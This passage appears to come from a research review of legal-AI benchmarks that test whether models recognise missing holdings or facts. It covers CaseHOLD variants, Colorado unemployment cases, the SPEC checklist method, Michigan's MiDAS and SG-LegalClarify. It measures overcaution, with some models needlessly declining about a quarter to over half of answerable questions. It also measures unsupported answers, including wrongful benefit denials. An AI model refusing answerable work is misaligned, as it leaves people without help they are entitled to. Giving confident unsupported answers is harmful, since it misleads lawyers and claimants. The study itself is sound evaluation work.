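Demir used the 5,314 questions in CaseHOLD's test set. In 1,670 of them, chosen at random, Demir replaced the right holding with another real one, picked by the same method as CaseHOLD's wrong options, so that "none" became the right answer. The other 3,644 kept the right holding. The replacements had an average similarity of 0.28 to the holdings they replaced, compared with 0.30 for CaseHOLD's original wrong options, so they should not stand out.

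In one question, a judge refuses to introduce, at a late stage, a remedy that seems fairer to the appellant in hindsight. The judge cites *In re Bernal*, a federal appeals ruling from 2000. In paraphrase, the options are:

- A: the remedy sought under the Fourth Amendment is suppression
- B: a remedy in a prison-conditions case must address actual injuries
- C: pursuing a remedy too late is no different from raising a claim too late
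- D: a retroactive award of benefits is a proper remedy
- E: when there is no evidence, the remedy is for the appeal court to enter judgment itself
- F: none of these

The right answer is F. All six generative models chose C, which is tempting because, like the passage, it concerns a remedy that comes too late. The other wrong options share little with the passage beyond the word "remedy".

The passage does not say what *Bernal* held, so a reader could hardly be sure from the passage alone that C is wrong. A model might reject C because it has memorised the case, or because C fits the passage too loosely. To test whether models depend on recognising cases, Demir used a check from Arvin's *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025), replacing the case names and citations in 406 questions with invented ones. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points, but all those questions listed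 the right holding. Picking the best of five holdings probably takes less knowledge of the case than ruling out all five, so memory may matter more when the right one is missing. Repeating the check on questions without the right holding would test this.

As in SQuAD 2.0, some supposedly unanswerable questions may have an answer, because a lawyer might accept a replacement as fitting its passage. Demir reports no human check of the 1,670 questions.

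### Models that write and models that only choose

Six of the ten models Demir tested are generative models, which write text, though in this test they could reply only with an option's letter. The other four are decision models, a type that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with a model called Jev. A decision model takes some text, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1.

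Decision models are cheap because they generate no text. On the original questions, Perplexity's pplx-decider scored 88.1%. The best generative model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 88.2% but cost about 55 times as much.

The probabilities are most useful if they are calibrated, so that answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found Jev's probabilities well calibrated across 37 datasets. But a decision model can choose "none" only if the program offers it, a limit that *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also mentions. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) gave three decision models the facts of European human-rights cases and a list of articles, none of which the state had violated. When the list had no "none" option, the models gave the article they ranked highest an average probability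 of 83% to 87%.

### Both error rates

The table below shows Demir's two error rates, under the names used for the earlier benchmarks. The last column is d′, which measures how well a model tells the two kinds of question apart. It is calculated from those rates in the same way as for the fire-safety results.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on original questions | Unsupported-answer rate | Needless-decline rate | d′ |
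|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% | 1.2 |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 84.9% | 41.0% | 9.5% | 1.5 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 72.2% | 60.8% | 9.5% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% | 2.0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 74.6% | 61.6% | 7.0% | 1.2 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 70.9% | 65.1% | 7.7% | 1.0 |
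| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 75.2% | 81.1% | 2.6% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 1.0 |

When the right holding was missing, the generative models still picked one of the others 37.8% to 85.6% of the time. A model's accuracy on the original questions predicted this poorly. Gemini and pplx-decider were equally accurate, but pplx-decider gave an unsupported answer 50% more often.

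Jev gave the fewest unsupported answers, but it also declined to answer about one in four questions that did list the right holding. Demir compares it with GLM 5.3 Flash, the generative model closest to it in price, which gave unsupported answers twice as often. Both have a d′ of about 1.2, so although Jev declines more readily, it seems no better than GLM at recognising when the right holding is missing.

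Jev's caution also does little to reduce its total number of wrong citations, because a model can pick a wrong holding even when the right one is listed. Across questions with and without the right holding listed, Demir's figures imply that Jev cited a wrong holding about 18% of the time and Gemini about 19%. Jev also needlessly declined to answer 18% of all questions, compared with 3% for Gemini.

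Untrained Qwen3-8B, which Demir tested separately, is a more extreme case. Its unsupported-answer rate was only 21.8%, lower than that of any model in the table, so it would rank first on that measure alone. But it also declined 58.1% of the questions it could have answered. It chose "none" most of the time whether or not the right holding was there, and its d′ was only 0.6.

Demir then trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce Jev's probabilities on 10,000 questions, a technique called distillation. The aim was a model that law firms could run on their own computers, since many cannot send client documents to an outside company. The distilled model closely matched Jev, with rates of 31.2% for unsupported answers and 24.6% for needless declines. A version trained on the right answers gave more unsupported answers (38.1%) but far fewer needless declines (7.2%). CaseHOLD's right answers can be taken from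 the court opinions without extra labelling, so imitating Jev makes more sense for tasks where nobody has labelled the answers.

### Choosing how cautious to be

A decision model normally chooses the option with the highest probability, but a user can make it more cautious by having it decline whenever the probability of "none" exceeds a set threshold. For example, a model that gives option C a probability of 45% and "none" 30% would normally choose C, but with a threshold of 25% it declines.

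A threshold can work well only if the model tends to give "none" a higher probability when the right holding is missing. Demir measures this with AUROC, the chance that the model gives "none" a higher probability on a randomly chosen question without its right holding than on a randomly chosen question with it. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Jev scored 0.784 and pplx-decider 0.887, so pplx-decider is better at telling the two kinds of question apart, even though Jev declines far more often by default.

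With its default setting, pplx-decider recognised 43.5% of the questions whose right holding was missing. Lowering the threshold for "none" raised that to 57.7%, but also raised its needless-decline rate from 1.8% to 4.2%. Gemini recognised 62.2% at the same 4.2% needless-decline rate.

The best threshold depends on k, the ratio of the harm from a wrong citation to the harm from an unnecessary lookup. In the example, C has a 55% chance of being wrong, so choosing it has an expected harm of 0.55k. Declining wastes a lookup only if the right holding was on the list, which has a 70% chance, so its expected harm is 0.70. If the two errors are equally bad (k = 1), the model should choose C. If a wrong citation is five times as bad, choosing C has an expected harm of 2.75 and the model should decline. This assumes the probabilities are calibrated. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*,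 cites a 1970 result by Chow for the general principle of answering only when the probability of being right passes a threshold set by how bad each kind of error is.

Moon found that stating the threshold in the prompt, though simpler, did not work on small open generative models answering general-knowledge questions. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% did not make them decline more often, but adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. The wording of the option to decline may therefore affect a benchmark's results more than the stated penalty for a mistake.

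Another option is to ask a generative model for its confidence. In a pilot, Demir had GPT-6 Luna state its confidence along with each answer. When the right holding was missing, its stated confidence in its wrong picks averaged 91%. Declining to answer whenever stated confidence fell below 90% cut the wrong picks considerably, but finding a suitable cut-off requires questions with known answers.

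### Accepting an answer only when two models agree

Demir also tried using one model to check another. Under the agreement rule, the user accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chooses the same option, and a person reviews the rest. Demir scores each set-up by its cost:

cost = k × wrong citations + reviews

Here, a "review" means an item sent to a person even though the right holding was listed. When the right holding is missing, sending the item to a person adds no work, because someone would have to look for the authority anyway.

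On the 3,720 questions that Demir kept for this comparison, Gemini alone gave a wrong citation on 18.4% and caused an unnecessary review on 3.0%. With the agreement rule, the figures were 9.4% and 12.7%. The table gives the cost per 100 questions for each method and for sending every question to a person. Sending every question to a person produces no wrong citations but about 69 unnecessary reviews per 100 questions, because about 69% of the questions list the right holding.

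| Set-up | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 21.4 | 95.0 | 187.0 |
| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 22.1 | 59.7 | 106.7 |
| A person reviews everything | 69 | 69 | 69 |

Compared with Gemini alone, the agreement rule prevents 9.0 wrong citations per 100 questions and adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews. If a wrong citation is k times as bad as an unnecessary review, using the second model is worthwhile when k is greater than about 1.08 (9.7/9.0). Above a k of about 6, it is better for a person to review everything. Demir likewise finds that when k is 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the questions to a person.

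Nobody seems to have measured k for legal research. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an extreme case in which an Alabama court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's legal fees because of AI fabrications. Suppose a lookup costs $100 of a lawyer's time. If one wrong citation in 100 led to a bill of that size, the average cost per wrong citation would be $550 and k would be 5.5. If only one in 1,000 did, k would be 0.55 and the second model would not be worth using. These estimates leave out other harm, such as a client losing a case.

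The break-even point also depends on Demir's choice to remove the right holding from 31% of the questions. If the right holding is missing less often in practice, the second model will prevent fewer wrong citations and cause more unnecessary reviews, so k would have to be higher for the rule to be worthwhile.

The rule missed half of Gemini's wrong citations because pplx-decider made the same mistake. A second model helps only when its mistakes differ from the first model's. On the *Bernal* question, a second generative model from Demir's list would not have caught the error, since all six chose C. Three of the four decision models correctly chose "none".

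### Whether Jev's caution carries over

Jev was much less cautious in other tests, including two on legal material. When Munot added a "none of the above" option to the human-rights cases in which the state had violated none of the listed articles, Jev chose it in only 37% of the 153 cases. GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose it in 17%, and Liquid AI's d1 in 7%. Munot's test asks a different kind of question from Demir's, though, because choosing "none" meant judging that the state had done nothing wrong, whereas in Demir's test a model has to notice that a court's reason for citing a case is not on the list.

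*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the ContractNLI questions about non-disclosure agreements. On 42 statements that the contracts did not mention, Jev was right 59.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84.9% of the time. On the statements that the contracts contradicted, of which there were only 13, Jev was right 92.3% of the time and Sonnet 66.0%. Jev's most persistent mistakes were mainly on statements the contracts did not mention, where it repeatedly found support or a contradiction that was not there.

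The wording of the option may explain some of the differences, because "none of these" is a statement about the list, while an option to hand the question to a stronger model requires a model to assess the reliability of its own answer. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) let Jev say that it could not reliably answer and that a stronger model should take over. Jev chose this option on 1.6% of a set of mostly non-legal questions, and on only 3 of the 40 questions that it got wrong without the option.

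*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. When the researchers replaced the right answer to clinical questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell for 21 of 23 model configurations. Two versions of Jev chose "none" about two-thirds of the time, close to the 70% in Demir's test. But when they kept all the original answers and added an option to abstain, Jev abstained on less than 5% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered barely changed.

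### What the CaseHOLD test leaves out

Demir's test removes the correct holding from a list, but Demir notes that authority can also be missing because a case has been overruled, comes from the wrong jurisdiction or does not exist. Courts do encounter these other problems. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, lists the categories in Charlotin's database, which include invented, overturned and misrepresented cases. A model that does well on Demir's test might still cite an overruled case, because a summary of the holding would look the same after the case was overruled.

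The questions all come from American court opinions in English, and Demir used one prompt for each kind of model. The models were asked which holding the court gave. This implies that one of the listed holdings is right, and only the sixth option suggests otherwise. Warning models that the right holding might be missing could reduce unsupported answers, but it would probably also make them decline more often when the right holding is listed.

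Most of the generative models are also small, cheap versions, and for those that have a reasoning setting, Demir used the lowest level above none. More reasoning might help them reject a list of wrong options. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the right answers to exam questions with "none of the other answers", which cut accuracy by 10% to 92.5%. The two models with the smallest drops, DeepSeek-R1-70B and OpenAI's o3-mini, were both reasoning models. But *AbstentionBench* found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer, so it is unclear whether more reasoning would help Demir's generative models. Rerunning the 1,670 questions at a higher setting, along with the 3,644 answerable ones, would show whether any improvement came from better recognising when the right ruling is missing or just from choosing "none" more often.

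## Withholding facts from unemployment benefit cases in Colorado

In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Robitschek and colleagues (2026) gave models the statutes and official guidance on unemployment benefits in Colorado but withheld facts about the claimant that the law makes relevant. Demir, by contrast, withheld the law and left the case unchanged. The Stanford researchers had access to the guides that the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment uses to train adjudicators, who decide these claims.

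### A pay cut with facts missing

In one case, an employer cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour. The employer says the cut is permanent and blames budget constraints. The worker quits within a week. The usual rate for the job in that area is $32 to $38 an hour. The question is whether the worker is eligible for unemployment benefits.

In Colorado, someone who quits over an unreasonable pay cut can receive full benefits. Under the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Colorado Employment Security Act 2021* (2021), the agency must consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, whether others in similar jobs agreed to the cut, the employer's finances and the state's economy. Afane and colleagues list a second requirement, that the worker objected and did not accept the new terms. The case description omits whether coworkers took the same cut or agreed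 to it, and whether the worker objected. Under the researchers' rules, the case is inconclusive because a factor that the statute tells the agency to consider is missing.

As in the fire-safety questions, the supplied text indicates which facts are missing. The Colorado statute lists the facts that matter, so a model can compare that list with the facts of the case.

Legal texts can't show whether the worker objected. Someone has to ask, and federal rules give that job to the agency. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 15-01* (2001) tells states to make a reasonable attempt to contact employers, claimants or others whenever they have too little information to decide, or the two sides' accounts conflict. It also warns against investigations so exhaustive that they delay payment, so a needless "inconclusive" is also harmful because it makes an unemployed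 person wait longer for money.

Later in a case, a missing fact can decide the outcome. In the Colorado Court of Appeals' *Sosa v. Indus. Claim Appeals Ofc. of State* (2011), a beef-packing company had fired a worker who tested positive for marijuana. The statute it relied on denies benefits only if a licensed or certified laboratory did the test. At the hearing, the company's witness could not remember which laboratory it was, and the company offered no evidence of a licence. The court ruled that the worker should get benefits because the company had failed to prove what the statute required, and it did not order any further inquiry. "Inconclusive" is therefore the right response only while the agency can still ask questions, which is the stage the Colorado benchmark imitates.

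### The 250 questions

The benchmark has 250 questions about eligibility issues such as quitting, being fired for misconduct, and availability for work. Some are general questions about the law. The researchers withheld one to four critical facts from 56% of the questions, so the right answer to those is "inconclusive". The other 44% contain everything needed to decide.

Afane and colleagues define the gap in a case as a set:

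G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by facts F in q}

Here q is the description of the case, F is the set of facts in it, and R is the set of requirements in the law and guidance. G contains every requirement that the facts do not satisfy. A system should decide only when G is empty. Otherwise it should answer "inconclusive" and name the missing information. In the pay-cut case, G contains both requirements: that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected.

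Read literally, the formula also covers cases where no facts are missing. If the worker had agreed in writing to the new rate, the requirement to object would be unmet and so belong to G, but an adjudicator could deny the claim at once. The researchers presumably mean G to include only requirements that the description leaves open. Labelling each requirement as met, failed or unknown would make this clear.

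The benchmark also assumes that a missing fact always prevents a decision, but in law a case can sometimes be decided without it. The court in *Sosa* distinguished an earlier decision in which the laboratory's status was also unknown. Benefits could still be denied in that case because the worker had admitted having marijuana in his system during working hours.

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests for this distinction in medicine. It uses scoring systems that give a patient points for each risk factor, and doctors act once the total reaches a threshold T. If some factors are unknown, the total could lie anywhere between a minimum S_min and a maximum S_max. The case is still decidable if S_min ≥ T or S_max < T. For example, one stroke-risk score has a threshold of 2 and gives 2 points for a previous stroke, so a patient who has had one is at high risk whatever the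 other answers are. Colorado's standards don't use scores, but an equivalent test would be whether any plausible answer to the missing question could change the outcome. A model that asked for every unstated fact would do well on the Colorado test but badly on one that included cases decidable without the missing facts.

### Asking for a clear determination

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about uploaded documents. They gave each system the same legal materials, and used first an ordinary prompt, then a detailed one that explained when to defer.

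| System | Ordinary prompt: complete / inconclusive / all | Detailed prompt: complete / inconclusive / all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% / 8% / 42% | 90% / 44% / 64% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% / 15% / 48% | 88% / 65% / 75% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% / 30% / 54% | 68% / 90% / 80% |
| NotebookLM | 90% / 8% / 44% | Not reported |

With the ordinary prompt, the four systems got 84% to 90% of the complete cases right but recognised only 8% to 30% of the inconclusive ones, so their unsupported-answer rates were 70% to 92%. A program that answered "inconclusive" to every case would score 56% overall, higher than any of the four systems.

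GPT 5.2, at least, did better when more facts were missing, and correctly deferred on 70% of the cases missing four. Cases missing only one fact look much like complete ones, and Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM each identified just 7% of them as incomplete.

Sonnet 4.5 usually erred against the claimant. It denied benefits in 94 of the 139 inconclusive cases (68%), although none contained a disqualifying fact. Judging from its scores, it approved benefits in about 34 others and deferred in about 11. A wrong denial leaves an unemployed person without income, though a wrong approval can also hurt a claimant because the agency may later demand the money back.

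The ordinary prompt probably made these results worse. It included the instruction to "provide clear determination and reasoning in one paragraph" and, unlike the fire-safety prompt, did not mention that models could decline. The Colorado figures are reasonable evidence of what happens when a busy adjudicator asks a chatbot for a decision, but weak evidence of whether models can recognise missing facts when asked to look for them.

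### What a more detailed prompt changed

The detailed prompt told models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to say what they needed, and not to assume unstated facts. It also told them to go through each statutory requirement, including deadlines and thresholds such as how severe or frequent the misconduct was.

By contrast, one instruction was to assume that the claimant was able and available to work and had earned enough to qualify, unless the case indicated otherwise. Adjudicators check these things in every claim, so without the instruction a model could reasonably call many of the "complete" cases incomplete. The ordinary prompt did not include this instruction, so some apparent mistakes on complete cases may have been sensible requests for information.

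GPT 5.2 changed most, recognising 90% of the inconclusive cases instead of 30%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. Afane and colleagues call this the determination-deferral trade-off and present over-correction as a general weakness of prompting, although their results are more mixed. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both kinds of case, and Gemini 3 gained 50 points on inconclusive cases while losing 2 points, or about two questions, on complete ones.

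With the detailed prompt, even GPT 5.2 became better at distinguishing inconclusive cases from complete ones, not just more cautious overall. With the ordinary prompt, it deferred on 30% of inconclusive cases, so its deferral rate was at most 30 percentage points higher on inconclusive cases than on complete ones. With the detailed prompt, it deferred on 90% of inconclusive cases and at most 32% of complete ones, since it answered 68% of the complete cases correctly, so the gap was at least 58 points.

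The medical results vary by model in a similar way. Watanabe and colleagues compared a basic prompt with one that told models to reason step by step and choose "Unable to determine" when uncertain. With the second prompt, Llama 4 Maverick improved from 64% to 86% on undecidable cases but fell from 81% to 62% on cases that were decidable despite missing information. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 43% to 67% on the undecidable cases and stayed at 100% on the decidable ones. The researchers conclude that models mostly adjust how often they defer in general. Across all models and prompts, they found that better scores on one kind of case tended to go with worse scores on the other, although Gemini is an exception.

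Afane and colleagues also combined the detailed prompt with five established techniques for making GPT 5.2 reason more, such as working step by step (chain of thought), exploring several lines of reasoning (tree of thoughts), and having several copies of the model debate. Overall accuracy was lower with every technique, at 61% to 71% compared with 80% for the detailed prompt alone, although they describe the benefits as marginal. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on complete cases from 68% to 87% but lowered it on inconclusive ones from 90% to 57%.

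Some models showed a similar trade-off in CALRK-Bench when they reasoned more. The medical errors suggest a possible cause. When Watanabe and colleagues' models reasoned step by step, 102 of their 125 wrong answers came from assuming a plausible value for a missing item and drawing a conclusion from it. But the effect of reasoning on deferral varies, even within one model. Step-by-step reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's score on undecidable medical cases from 11% to 57%, compared with a prompt that asked only for the final judgement.

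When the researchers told GPT 5.2 to look for gaps while using these techniques, it recognised 84% to 96% of inconclusive cases, but its accuracy on complete cases was 50% to 74%.

### Making a checklist before deciding

The researchers' own method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), splits the work into stages. Each of its three "agents" is a separate use of the same language model, Sonnet 4.5 in the main test, with its own instructions. An initial planning step writes those instructions to suit the question. The method then works as follows:

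1. A search step copies the relevant statutes, guidance and case law as whole passages, so that a requirement with several parts stays together.
2. The first agent turns the passages into a checklist of required elements, factors to consider and principles from court rulings. It does not assess the case.
3. The second agent compares each item with the case. It marks the item as satisfied, quoting the relevant words, or as unaddressed. It then judges whether each unaddressed item is critical or irrelevant to this case.
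4. The third agent reviews the checklist and the second agent's work, and can overturn its findings in either direction.
5. If a critical gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts to find out. Otherwise it decides the case.

For the pay cut, the first agent should list the worker's objection as a requirement, and the second should find that the description doesn't mention one. The third should consider whether quitting within a week is enough to infer an objection. Its instructions allow reasonable inferences from stated facts, but the method forbids treating silence as evidence for either side, so the result depends on how the model applies those two rules.

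The agents must also avoid excessive caution by accepting stated facts without demanding proof, unless another stated fact contradicts them. If the worker and the employer disagree about something that decides the case, the second agent flags the conflict as a gap.

SPEC got 89% of both the complete and the inconclusive cases right. The fairest comparison is with Sonnet 4.5 using the detailed prompt, which got 90% of the complete cases and 44% of the inconclusive ones right. With SPEC, the same model recognised twice as many of the inconclusive cases, and its accuracy on complete cases fell by only one percentage point.

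To find out which parts mattered, the researchers ran simpler versions:

| Version | Complete | Inconclusive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Fixed instructions instead of tailored ones | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| First and second agents merged | 85% | 73% | 78% |
| Second and third agents merged | 85% | 70% | 77% |
| All three agents merged | 83% | 75% | 78% |

Afane and colleagues conclude that the supervisory third agent contributes most, because accuracy on inconclusive cases fell furthest when they merged it with the second. But merging all three agents also removes the independent supervisor, and that version did slightly better on these cases than the one that merged only the second and third. The three merged versions differ by at most about seven questions out of 139, which is too few to single out one agent, though having three separate stages does seem to help.

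A single agent that makes the checklist, checks the facts and reviews its own work recognises 75% of inconclusive cases, compared with 44% for the detailed prompt. This gain of 31 percentage points is about two-thirds of SPEC's. An agency that cannot afford several model calls per claim might get much of the benefit from one call, but it would lose some accuracy on complete cases.

### Whether the 89% would hold elsewhere

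A method's test score can be too high if its designers improved the method using the test questions. Afane and colleagues describe a single set of 250 questions, and neither their paper nor the guide to their released code mentions a separate set for developing the prompts. Some of SPEC's rules look like corrections of particular mistakes, such as the rule that a case can mention a contract without establishing that anyone broke it. It is unclear whether the researchers wrote such rules after seeing errors on the test questions. If they did, SPEC's score of 89% overstates how well it would do on new cases. The comparison with the detailed prompt would be less affected, because that prompt includes the same principles.

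The way the researchers made the questions may also favour SPEC, because they removed legally required facts from complete cases, and SPEC lists those facts and checks whether any are missing. Real files are messier, as the researchers acknowledge. Information may be ambiguous instead of absent, and people may disagree about whether a fact matters. A better test of both concerns would use old claims, with the prompts fixed in advance and experienced adjudicators judging which claims needed more information.

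SPEC's even balance between complete and incomplete cases also depends on the model. With GPT 5.2 it deferred more readily, including on complete cases, while with Gemini 3 it decided more readily and missed more gaps.

Afane and colleagues argue that SPEC's advantage would probably be greater in practice, because adjudicators in another study sought more facts in 87% of claims. In that study, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight Colorado adjudicators work through a sample of 200 past claims. All the claims came from workers who had quit, and the researchers selected them partly by whether the agency had originally sent follow-up questions. The rate across all unemployment claims could be much lower, since a layoff that the employer does not dispute may need no follow-up.

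Even if 87% of cases were inconclusive and accuracy on each kind of case stayed the same, SPEC would still score 89%, but GPT 5.2 with the detailed prompt would rise from 80% to 87%. GPT 5.2 using tree of thoughts and the instruction to look for gaps would score 90%, despite getting nearly half of the complete cases wrong. Answering "inconclusive" every time would score 87%.

When most cases need more facts, telling an adjudicator what to ask is more useful than saying that something is missing. The Colorado benchmark gives a model credit for answering "inconclusive" without checking whether it named the right missing fact, a skill that the SG-LegalClarify benchmark addresses. Magesh and colleagues tested a tool that suggested topics and drafted follow-up questions, which each adjudicator used in alternating weeks. The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be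 chance, and reviewers showed no clear preference between drafts written with and without it when they did not know which were which. They tended to prefer the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, but this was based on only 90 comparisons. The adjudicators in the trial may have been unusually skilled, or more careful than usual because they were in a trial.

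Afane and colleagues note other limits. They studied one kind of benefit in one state, and SPEC costs more to run than a single prompt. They also did not test SPEC in a conversation where an adjudicator could supply the missing facts. They released the questions, but the agency's guides are internal documents, so other researchers can't fully reproduce the results.

### When Michigan treated silence as fraud

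Afane and colleagues cite Michigan as a warning about systems that decide without enough facts. In 2013 the state introduced MiDAS, which searched unemployment records for discrepancies and could find a claimant guilty of fraud with no human involved. A federal judge described how it worked in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020). When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. It recorded the same thing if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said they had made an honest mistake.

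Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits until June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, but she says she did not know it was there. A year later, the agency found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. Another claimant said the agency had sent questionnaires to her old address.

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system often accused people without all the information it needed, because of a fault in importing records.

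The 93% in that headline is the error rate for the cases the state reviewed first, not for all the fraud findings. The system flagged 53,633 cases in total, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state then reviewed about 28,000 more fraud cases from the same period. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had looked at that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Tens of thousands of findings were still wrong. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. Some lost their homes or went bankrupt. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of those accused.

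MiDAS followed fixed rules chosen by the agency and was not a language model. The judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Afane and colleagues say that its designers had not equipped it to recognise insufficient information. With the questionnaires, however, the system did register that an answer was missing, and its rules counted that as proof of fraud.

MiDAS is an exception to the researchers' account of older rule-based legal systems, which they say deferred when a required fact was unavailable. It had explicit rules but decided cases without the required facts. A checklist like SPEC's protects claimants only if an empty entry prompts someone to ask a question and the question reaches the person who can answer it. Michigan stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

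## Asking for what is missing and answering only the supported part

Lawyers usually ask the client for a missing fact, and if they can answer only part of a question, they answer that part. Few of the tests so far give models credit for doing either. The Colorado benchmark counts "inconclusive" as correct even if the model names the wrong missing fact, and the fire-safety test accepts only an option's number as an answer.

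### Asking a simulated client

SG-LegalClarify tests whether models ask for missing facts before answering questions about Singapore law. The American company Scale AI built it with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Sehwag (2026) announced it on 12 November in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*.

Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions in ten areas, including criminal, employment, property and family law. In 760 of the questions, they left out facts that affect the answer. Each of the 760 also has a version with those facts restored, so there are 1,860 scenarios in total, of which 760 are incomplete and 1,100 are complete.

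In Sehwag's example, a driver caught speeding on an expressway asks what penalty to expect. The penalty depends on the type of vehicle, its speed and how many demerit points the driver already has. If the question omits these facts, the model can request them from a simulated user, a program that plays the driver, before it answers.

A panel of three language models grades the responses against 12,546 criteria written by experts. The criteria cover whether a response identifies the legal issues, states the right rule, applies it to the facts and reaches the right conclusion. The main score is the share of mandatory criteria met, so a response can earn a fairly high score and still get the penalty wrong.

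Scale AI tested 19 models. Without web search, they met an average of 53.8% of the mandatory criteria, and the best model met 69.8%. With web search, the average was 63.0% and the best score was 77.8%. Scale AI has not published scores for named models, and no paper or dataset seems to have appeared. In July, Scale AI (2026) said it planned to release part of the benchmark where possible.

In the published averages, models without web search asked a question in about 61% of the incomplete scenarios and a needless one in about 28% of the complete ones. These rates give a d′ of about 0.9 for how well the models judged when to ask, slightly below the range for the ten models in Demir's main comparison (1.0 to 2.0). However, the two tests differ in many ways, and averaging over models that ask more or less readily tends to lower d′.

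These figures measure something slightly different from the unsupported-answer and needless-decline rates. A model that asks nothing might still respond well by setting out the penalty for each type of vehicle and range of speeds. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless decline, because the driver can reply and then get an answer.

Models may also fail to ask for missing facts because they lack the relevant legal knowledge. The Colorado researchers supplied the statute that lists the relevant facts, but in SG-LegalClarify a model has to rely on its training or find the law online. A model is unlikely to ask about demerit points if it hasn't learned or found that they affect the penalty. Even with web search, the models met only 56.5% of the criteria for stating the right rule. Running the incomplete scenarios again with the relevant statutes in the prompt would show how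 many of the unasked questions are due to missing legal knowledge.

On average, the models asked for roughly 39% of the missing facts that experts considered relevant. If that average counts scenarios where they asked nothing as zero, they asked for roughly 64% of the facts when they asked anything (0.39 ÷ 0.61). For the speeding driver, that would be about two of the three facts.

Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the right conclusion only 55.6% of the time. They reached a wrong one 32.1% of the time and gave no conclusion in the other 12.3% of runs. To interpret this, we would need to know the models' accuracy on the complete versions of the same questions. If that is also about 56%, the errors come from poor legal reasoning or knowledge, not from gathering the facts through conversation.

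### What makes a question useful

Two Chinese benchmarks examine the questions themselves more closely. *LeCoDe* (2025) contains 3,696 legal consultations transcribed from video, with 110,008 turns of dialogue, or about 30 per consultation. Annotators with legal expertise marked the key facts in each consultation and how important they were. A benchmark could use such labels to penalise a model more for missing a decisive fact than a minor one.

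*LexPilot* (2026) tests whether models can ask good questions separately from whether they choose to ask. With the original prompt, models could skip clarification and predict a verdict, so the researchers told them to ask a question. Models had up to two attempts and passed if a judge model found at least one question both relevant to the point at issue and answerable from the facts of the case. LegalOne-8B, a legal model, did relatively well at detecting omissions but worse than most general models at asking questions. A model that correctly answers "inconclusive" may therefore still be poor at telling a client what to find out.

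Simulated users are also easier to question than real ones. A program playing a driver can report the exact number of demerit points if its instructions include it, but a real driver may not know the number or may not understand why it matters.

### Scoring each part of a question

Sometimes the supplied text supports an answer to only part of a question, and nobody is available to provide the missing information. *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot study by the independent researcher Vahid Mohammadi, tests whether models answer only that part.

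The pilot covers British immigration, international education and software tools. Some of its questions concern legal rules, such as whether a visa holder's spouse may work, but the models received short summaries that Mohammadi wrote himself and no statutes or court rulings.

Mohammadi used five scenarios, each with a three-part question. One question asks whether a visa applicant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the family is covered. Mohammadi ran each scenario with six selections of text: the text for each part alone, for the first and second parts together, for the first and third together, and for all three. Across the resulting 30 cases, the text covers 50 question parts and does not cover the other 40.

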